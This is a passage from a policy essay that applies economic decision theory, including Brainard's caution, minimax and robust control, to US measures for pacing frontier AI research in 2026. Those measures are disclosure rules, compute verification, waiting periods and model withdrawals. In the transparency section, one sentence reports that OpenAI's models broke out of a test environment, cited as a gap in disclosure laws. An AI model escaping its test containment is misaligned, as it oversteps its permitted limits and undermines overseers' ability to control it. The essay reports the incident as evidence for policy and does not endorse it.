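The first reply is only partly convincing for AI. A government may not know whether the chance of compounding is 10 or 40 percent, yet be confident that compounding is more likely than an elaborate scenario in which a light restriction causes a catastrophe. Minimax makes no use of that knowledge. The second reply is reasonable when losses change smoothly from model to model, but it doesn't help with the jump between a restriction that always helps a little and one that might do slight harm.

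Barlevy cites the economist Marciano Siniscalchi, who denies that any canon of rationality requires everyone to find the consequences of minimax uncomfortable. Another economist, Menahem Yaari, showed that people who maximise expected utility can also fall for certain money-losing deals. Defenders of minimax often cite a 1989 theorem by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, which lists conditions on a person's preferences under which she behaves as if she feared the worst from a set of probabilities. Barlevy points out that the theorem shows such behaviour is coherent but does not show that anyone ought to adopt it.

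His conclusion is close to that of the economist Charles Manski, whom he quotes as saying that "the appeal of the maximin rule is a personal rather than normative matter". (Maximin is the same rule as minimax, stated in terms of gains.) On this view, no criterion is compulsory when probabilities are missing. Personal preference may be enough reason for a hiker who bears all the consequences himself, but an official choosing for millions of people can hardly defend a strict or lax rule that way. She should at least say which criterion she used and whether another would have led to a different policy.

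### How much distrust is reasonable

A government that uses robust control must choose θ, the penalty on departures from its trusted model. Barlevy describes one way to make this choice less arbitrary, which is to guard only against models that past data could not easily reject.

Economists measure this with a detection-error probability. An analyst sees data that are equally likely to come from the trusted model or the feared one, and picks whichever model fits better. The detection-error probability is the chance that she picks the wrong one. At 50 percent she does no better than guessing, and near zero she is almost always right.

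The earlier example of a government that distrusts its forecast gives some idea of the numbers. There the feared model added a constant amount to the gap, the policy effect had a variance of 0.25, and the forecast gap was 1. If the shock has a variance of 1 and each observation is independent, the detection-error probabilities are:

| θ | Feared addition to the gap | With 10 observations | With 160 observations |
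|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 47% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 43% | 24% |
| 1.1 | 0.22 | 36% | 8% |

A central bank with forty years of quarterly data has 160 observations. If it ignored any feared model with a detection-error probability below 10 percent, it could rule out a θ of 1.1 but not a θ of 2. A government with only ten observations could not rule out any θ using the same threshold, because the probability is about 35 percent even at the breakdown point.

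That matters fairly little for this kind of distrust, because the best response stays between 0.80 and 1 whatever θ is. It matters much more for the policy effect, where the worst-case rule swung between a heavy restriction and none. If nobody has tried a restriction, there are no data on its effect. The detection-error probability is then 50 percent for every effect anyone might fear, so the method gives no guidance where a government most needs it.

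Another check is to ask what one would have to believe for the robust policy to be best on average. Hansen and Sargent quote the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1952 that a minimax solution is reasonable only if one finds the least favourable probabilities reasonable. In the table with two models, the least favourable probability of compounding, which makes the government's best expected loss as high as possible, is 1. The minimax choice is therefore the strong restriction, as it would be if compounding were certain, though any probability above 1/2 would justify the same choice. An official who finds 1/2 far too high has a reason to reject the minimax answer, even if she can't say what the right probability is.

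Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, applied this check to four models in use at the European Central Bank. Protecting against the worst of the four reduced expected performance moderately. But the probabilities that would justify doing so gave heavy weight to one model, so a bank that thought that model implausible would be giving up performance for protection it did not want. Despite his objections, Sims also saw some value in calculating the minimax policy for this purpose, because it can alert policymakers to beliefs that seem plausible on reflection and lead to very different decisions.

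Current theory emphasizes this kind of exploration more than finding a single correct θ. Hansen and Sargent (2023) propose varying both of their penalties and recording how the best decision and the worst-case probabilities change. Officials can then see which doubts affect the decision and judge whether the worst-case probabilities are worth taking seriously. In *Beyond Risk*, a set of slides on climate policy, Hansen (2026) stresses that these probabilities are not meant to represent the policymaker's beliefs. In the climate model he describes, stronger aversion to uncertainty raises investment in research, mainly because the research might produce a technology that replaces dirty energy.

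*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) sets out axioms for a related criterion. The decision maker starts with several models, each with a substantive rationale, but regards them all as simplifications. She guards against the worst of these models and also against probabilities that are close to one of them but match none.

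A small change to the two-model table shows how the second kind of protection can matter. Suppose that if the gap compounds, the strong restriction leads to a loss of 0 or 14 with equal probability, instead of a certain loss of 7. The average loss is still 7, so a government that trusts each model's probabilities and guards only against the worse model still chooses the strong restriction. If it also distrusts those probabilities, it can apply the exponential formula from robust control within each model. At θ = 4, the strong restriction's worst-case value rises from 7 to 11.3, still below the light restriction's 12. At θ = 2, it rises to 12.6, so the government switches to the light restriction.

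The switch happens at a θ of about 2.9, where the feared chance of the bad outcome under the strong restriction is about 99 percent instead of 50 percent. Few officials would find 99 percent plausible, so this particular doubt is a poor reason to give up the strong restriction.

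## What the results imply for actual government measures

By late 2026 the US government could choose from several measures. Some would slow AI research, and some would only improve what officials know about it. Officials understand the effects of some measures much better than those of others.

### The measures on the table

The first proposal came from employees of the leading AI companies. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they wrote that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option of slowing down later and did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories at the launch on 28 July, and the number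 later passed 1,300. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

IFP examined the letter's case and found it uncertain but strong enough to justify preparation. It proposed 23 measures, including a larger budget for the government's AI testing centre, research on ways to check how companies use their chips, better defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses, and tighter controls on chip exports. IFP chose them by five criteria. A measure should:

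- target only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks turn out to be small;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

None of the 23 measures limits the pace of research. If limits become necessary, IFP wants thresholds to be agreed in advance, and it wants companies that cross one to move staff and computing power out of the riskiest research.

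Amodei went further in November and proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside each company. According to passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the government could also block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company with a much stronger new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. Amodei still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

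The government had already acted twice in June. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Officials had earlier considered 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The order expressly gives the government no authority to require licences.

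Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) argues that the government now licenses models in practice, regardless of the order's wording.

In September six companies signed a one-page White House accord that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as deliberately light-touch. The accord provides for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, but leaves the companies to police themselves.

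### What the critics say

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December 2026 in *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture means an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. A large company can afford risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators more easily than a small one, so a safety law might protect today's leaders from competition. Sacks was much happier with the September accord, which he said showed the companies "accepting responsibility".

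In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is also suspicious of Amodei but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares. But he thinks that letting a few companies race without restraint is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and he doubts that the industry should police itself.

Regulatory capture and the harm from driving researchers abroad are both reasons to restrict less that Brainard's rule does not cover. How serious capture is depends on the measure. The charge of capture applies fairly well to compulsory audits. It applies less well to a waiting period that covers only models well ahead of the field, because that holds back the leader while others catch up.

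Other critics think a slowdown is impossible. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that there was "zero chance" of one and that Elon Musk would never slow down. By September, according to Karpf, Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's first proposal, though praising a proposal is much easier than following it. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) says the difficulty is persuading rival states to commit to any institution that might lose them a competitive advantage.

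### Sorting the measures

Whether a government should use a measure cautiously or forcefully depends on what it doubts about that measure. This way of classifying measures is an inference from the economists' results, and nobody has tested it.

| Measure | How well its effect is known | Could it backfire? | What it acts on | What the results recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules | Fairly well, as a source of information | A little, by informing or alarming rivals | Knowledge of the gap and its growth | Adopt early; no reason for attenuation |
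| Verification tools | Poorly, since none is mature | Mainly through false confidence | Uncertainty about later restrictions | Invest now; restrict more firmly once they work |
| Waiting periods | Direction fairly clear, size very uncertain | Yes, if less careful rivals take the lead | Growth of the gap | Start early, with mild attenuation |
| Withdrawal orders | Poorly, including the direction | Yes, by taking tools from defenders | Harm from released models | Keep them brief and partial, if used at all |

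#### Transparency rules

A disclosure rule barely changes the pace of research, but it is valuable because it lets the government choose a better restriction afterwards. Suppose the forecast gap is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and the policy effect averages 1 with a variance of 0.25, as in the main example of Brainard's rule. A government that has to act without knowing the gap restricts by 0.8 and has an expected loss of 1.20. If disclosure reveals the gap first, the government restricts by 0 or 1.6, and the expected loss falls to 0.40.

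Disclosure reduces the expected loss by 0.80, but only because the government can act on what it learns. The reduction falls to 0.20 if the policy effect has a standard deviation of 2, and to zero if no restriction is available. Information about AI progress is therefore more useful to a government that also has a restriction whose effects it understands, which is an argument for developing both together.

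Since disclosure restricts nothing, uncertainty about k gives no reason to weaken it. Better disclosure also meets IFP's third criterion, because officials can use it even if AI research never runs out of control. Current disclosure requirements have substantial gaps. IFP notes that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had broken out of a test environment in July. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced that month, would require companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

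IFP would require companies to disclose how they manage risk but let them choose whether to publish how fast their models are improving and how much of their research AI does. A government needs those last two figures most to estimate the gap and its persistence. IFP thinks the commercial and security objections to publishing them are manageable. If so, the case for requiring at least a confidential report looks strong. Confidential reports would also avoid the risk that news of one company's fast progress makes the others hurry.

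The June order's voluntary access also yields information, but less of it. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes a classified test that decides whether the scheme covers a model, based on its ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking might not be covered. The 30 days also come before release, by which time a company may have used the model in its own research for months. The companies moving fastest may have the most reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme, so it could fail when the government needs it most. Mondaq expects pressure from national security officials to make participation close to compulsory in practice, which would reduce that problem.

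#### Verification tools

IFP describes four kinds of verification tools that would let one party check how another uses its computing power. Meters in a data centre could record power use and other signals that indicate what kind of work is running. Chips could contain secure mechanisms for confirming claims about their use. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of computations to see whether the results match. A trusted AI system could examine a company's secret records, report only whether the company had kept an agreement, and then have its memory of them erased.

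These tools make a later restriction more reliable, but they don't slow anything by themselves. In the main example, halving the standard deviation of the policy effect from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the lowest expected loss from 0.20 to 0.06 and raises the best response from 0.80 to 0.94. So Brainard's result, usually quoted as advice to do less, also shows the value of learning how well a policy works.

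Verification would also allow more precise restrictions. A government that cannot tell dangerous research from ordinary use may have to shut down both, and IFP warns that "pacing" could then become a euphemism for pausing. Currently, the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce a limit within one country, but IFP expects a reliable agreement between countries would need large-scale inspections or closed data centres.

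None of these tools is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them. The main danger is that a tool seems to work but doesn't, and officials trust a measured slowdown that never happened. To address this, IFP sensibly proposes a contest in which teams receive real computing clusters, sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected. The teams would in effect play the role of robust control's imagined opponent.

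Good verification tools would not make any country sign an agreement. According to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), the president turned down such cooperation in October despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping. However, the White House had taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. IFP answers such doubts by pointing to the history of nuclear arms control, where countries often would not sign until they could check compliance. If that precedent holds, verification is necessary for an agreement but far from sufficient.

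#### Waiting periods

A waiting period slows the loop in which each model helps build the next. Suppose the gap grows by 20 percent with each new model, and a new model takes four months. The gap then grows by 73 percent in a year. A 60-day wait that stretches the cycle to six months reduces this to 44 percent, and a 90-day wait reduces it to 37 percent. Yearly growth falls because fewer models arrive in a year, with the growth per model unchanged.

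This arithmetic probably overstates the policy's effect, because people and older models keep working during the wait. Lifland, who models AI progress at the AI Futures Project, generously assumes that a 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. In his median estimates, the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that both figures are highly uncertain.

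Anthropic has offered to try a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping this wait in place throughout the period of rapid acceleration would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. In November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also postponed a large training run by six weeks. Lifland's model gives this postponement a median effect of only two or three days because research continued, though he thinks the model somewhat understates the effect. The length of a delay is therefore a poor guide to its effect, and the 14-day experiment could be useful for learning about k.

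Brainard's rule shortens a wait whose effect is uncertain. If a government sure of the effect would choose 90 days, the rule gives 72 days when the standard deviation of the effect is half its average, and 60 days only when it is about 71 percent of the average. Amodei's whole range is therefore compatible with a fair amount of caution. Uncertainty about whether the gap compounds favors a longer wait if waiting has downsides.

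Another reason not to attenuate much is that a wait limits the use of AI in research, so its effect should be largest when AI proves a better researcher than expected. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models at capability thresholds. A cap would also slow progress driven by people or older models, which a wait might not, so a government could reasonably combine a cap with a wait.

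A rule that covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities gives companies a reason to improve in small steps, none of which triggers it. A general index might also miss a model that is good mainly at AI research, as Anthropic's index nearly did with Model 2. The rule would need to count cumulative improvement and test research ability directly.

A wait would most plausibly backfire by letting foreign rivals catch up. IFP estimates that Chinese models and models with freely downloadable weights trail the frontier by about eight months. If each 90-day wait delayed the leaders by a full three months and didn't delay rivals, three waits would use up that lead. The lead would shrink less if rivals progress partly by copying American models, because the waits would leave them less to copy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that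 the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the lead, and therefore wants an international agreement.

A government using the strict worst-case rule might reject any waiting period because a reckless rival could overtake it. This is more likely than some of the backfires considered earlier, so officials should estimate its probability. They could also start with a shorter waiting period and lengthen it if other countries adopted the same requirement.

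#### Withdrawal orders

The June withdrawal shows how hard it can be to tell even the direction of a measure's effect. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes it as a directive to halt foreign use of the two models. Keeping a model that is very good at finding software flaws away from attackers has an obvious benefit, but defenders use the same model. *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (Kelley, 2026) reports that more than 30 experts asked the government to reverse the decision, citing international competition and the need to patch vulnerable networks.

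An order that only stops customers from using a model does little to slow research, because the company can keep using the model to build the next one. The order does give society time to prepare. But if it also slows that preparation, the pace of research society can handle falls, and the gap between that pace and the actual one widens.

Suppose the gap is 1, and officials think an order is equally likely to narrow it by 0.3 or widen it by 0.1. The order's expected loss is 0.85, against 1 for doing nothing, so a government minimising expected loss issues it. The order's largest possible loss is 1.21, which exceeds 1, so a government using minimax does not issue it. Minimax regret favours the order, because failing to issue a useful order raises the loss by more than issuing a harmful one does.

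Brainard's rule assumes a restriction of adjustable size, but an order to withdraw a model is closer to all-or-nothing. A measure that comes in only one size has a lower expected loss than doing nothing if that size is less than twice Brainard's response. This limit is 1.6 in the main example and 0.4 when the policy effect has a standard deviation of 2. Officials can also make the order adjustable by shortening it (this one lasted 19 days), limiting it to certain customers, or exempting the people who repair critical software. The exemption keeps most of the benefit and removes the most likely way for the order to backfire.

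A withdrawal order also has almost no effect once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer then loses control of the model. IFP estimates that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026. It also thinks the government might not have needed to restrict Mythos at all if software had been secure and repairs fast.

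The strongest argument for such an order is that wrongly withholding it could do much more harm than wrongly issuing it. If officials had good evidence that a model was about to enable an irreversible disaster, a brief and complete withdrawal could be right even if its effect was poorly known. This resembles Powell's first exception. The argument supports having emergency powers, but it is a poor argument for using them as the ordinary way to control the pace of AI.

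### How expectations can defeat caution

In all these cases companies react to the restriction they face, but they may also react to the one they expect. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020) show in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* that such reactions to expected policy can make Brainard's caution counterproductive for the policymaker.

In their example, a central bank faces a shock that will lower inflation. It could cut interest rates enough to cancel the shock, but it is unsure how well rate cuts work, so it plans a smaller cut and accepts inflation a little below target. Firms foresee the lower inflation and raise their prices by less, which pushes inflation down further. The bank has to cut again, and firms expect that cut to fall short too.

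To apply this to AI, let g be the gap that companies expect, and suppose it feeds one for one into the actual gap. Leaving out the shock u, which does not affect the response,

y = x + g − (k + e)r

Use the main example again, with x = 1, k = 1 and σ² = 0.25. By the time the government acts, companies have made their plans, so it takes g as given. It faces a gap of 1 + g, and under Brainard's rule it restricts by

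r = 0.8(1 + g)

which leaves an average gap of 0.2(1 + g). If companies expect no gap, the restriction is 0.80 and the remaining gap is 0.20. But companies that foresee a gap of 0.20 speed up by that amount. The government then faces 1.20, restricts by 0.96 and leaves 0.24. When companies expect 0.24, the restriction becomes 0.99 and the gap 0.25. The process settles where companies expect exactly the gap they get:

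g = 0.2(1 + g), so g = 0.25 and r = 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.0

The cautious government ends up restricting by the full 1.0 and still has a gap of 0.25, more than the 0.20 it was willing to accept. Its expected loss is 0.31. A government that ignored the uncertainty would also have restricted by 1.0, but companies would have expected no gap, and its loss would have been 0.25. Dupraz and colleagues call this the cautiousness bias.

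The restriction cannot stay below 1 because companies' expectations add to the gap one for one. If it did, the gap would always exceed what companies expected, and they would keep revising their plans upwards. The government's caution determines only how large the expected gap must become before it responds in full.

The result applies to changes that firms expect. If a shock surprises them, they have no time to adjust their expectations, and Brainard's 0.80 is still the best response. In a version where firms learn gradually, the bank manages a smaller response at first but has to catch up later as expectations shift. The bias also appears in economists' most common model of price-setting, where firms look ahead.

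One remedy is to appoint an official who is less cautious than the public. An official who gave the variance of the outcome half its proper weight would respond to 89 percent of any gap. The expected loss would fall from 0.31 to 0.27 for a foreseen gap of 1, but rise from 0.20 to 0.21 for an unforeseen gap of 1.

### Would companies and rival states react this way?

The result carries over only if AI companies work faster when they expect the whole industry to move fast. The July letter supports this assumption, since its signatories say that competition keeps each company from slowing alone. Companies must also see the acceleration coming, which is a more plausible assumption here than in monetary policy. A central bank and the public often learn of a shock at about the same time, but AI companies usually know about their own acceleration well before the government does.

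Companies would also have to expect the government to hold back, and recent history gives them some reason to. Trump postponed a broader version of the June order on the day he was due to sign it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The review period shrank from 90 days to 30, and the September accord left the companies to police themselves. But the June withdrawal was more severe than most companies would have predicted from an order that disclaimed licensing.

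The one-for-one effect of expectations is the weakest part of the comparison. A firm that expects prices to rise by 3 percent can raise its own by 3 percent tomorrow, but an AI company that expects its rivals to move faster needs more chips and researchers to keep up. If the company is already using all it has, expectations can hardly speed up its work this year, though they could still lead it to order more data centres or skip some safety tests.

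Rival states might even react in the opposite direction. A country that saw the United States slowing might hurry to take the lead, and a smaller expected gap would then produce a larger actual one. The next table covers both possibilities, for x = 1 and the same policy effect as before. It compares a government that decides after others have made their plans with one that announces the best rule beforehand and keeps to it.

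| Share of the expected gap that feeds into the actual gap | Restriction decided afterwards | Gap | Loss | Restriction announced beforehand | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 |

The government should announce a stricter restriction than Brainard's 0.80 if others slow down when they expect a slower pace, and a lighter one if they speed up to exploit that slower pace.

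Amodei and Lifland disagree about China partly because they expect opposite reactions to a pause. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, in part to show China that the United States is serious and make an agreement more likely. Amodei argues against a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Nobody has good evidence about which reaction to expect, and it could differ between a company in California and a government in Beijing. Chinese developers are some months behind, so for now their expectations affect the pace at the frontier mainly through American fears of losing the lead.

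### What an announced rule could do

When companies react to policy as the public reacts to a central bank, announcing a rule helps by changing what companies expect before they plan. In the last row of the table, a government that promises the full response imposes the same restriction as the cautious one, but companies don't speed up in the expectation that part of the gap will remain.

The promise would be hard to keep. Once companies have planned for a gap of zero, the government could lower its expected loss from 0.25 to 0.20 by easing the restriction from 1.0 to 0.80. It would be tempted to do so, and it could reasonably cite uncertainty about the policy's effect. Companies that foresaw this would not believe the promise in the first place, and the government would be back at a gap of 0.25.

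A law is harder to relax than an official's decision, which is an advantage here, although slow amendment is usually a drawback when nobody knows how well a policy works. The existing arrangements give companies much less to rely on than a law would. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. The director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision about which models the scheme covers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). By October, the government had not published the framework. Hendrix took the June withdrawal as further evidence that everyone involved needed a more stable system.

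A useful rule could state in advance how the restriction will change with the evidence, instead of fixing it for years. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on evaluating dangerous capabilities, contains an early version. Whenever a model fails a set of safety tests, its developer pauses certain work and tells the other developers, who pause related work too. The developer resumes only once adequate precautions are in place. IFP's thresholds work in a similar way. The trigger would have to be hard for companies to manipulate, or they would work on improving the measurement instead of reducing the risk.

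Under Amodei's proposal, the law would set the initial waiting period and the agency could only lengthen it. This suits the problem well because the agency could not give in to the temptation to ease off after companies had made their plans. But it also could not shorten a wait that turned out to be too long, so Congress should set an initial wait that it could defend even if the policy worked better than expected.

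Dupraz and his co-authors also found that a central bank able to commit itself should respond in full to what firms can foresee and keep Brainard's caution for surprises. For AI, that would mean a published schedule of waits for the steady progress that companies can predict. A model that proved unexpectedly dangerous would call for a separate emergency power, which officials could use more sparingly while they learned what the model could do.
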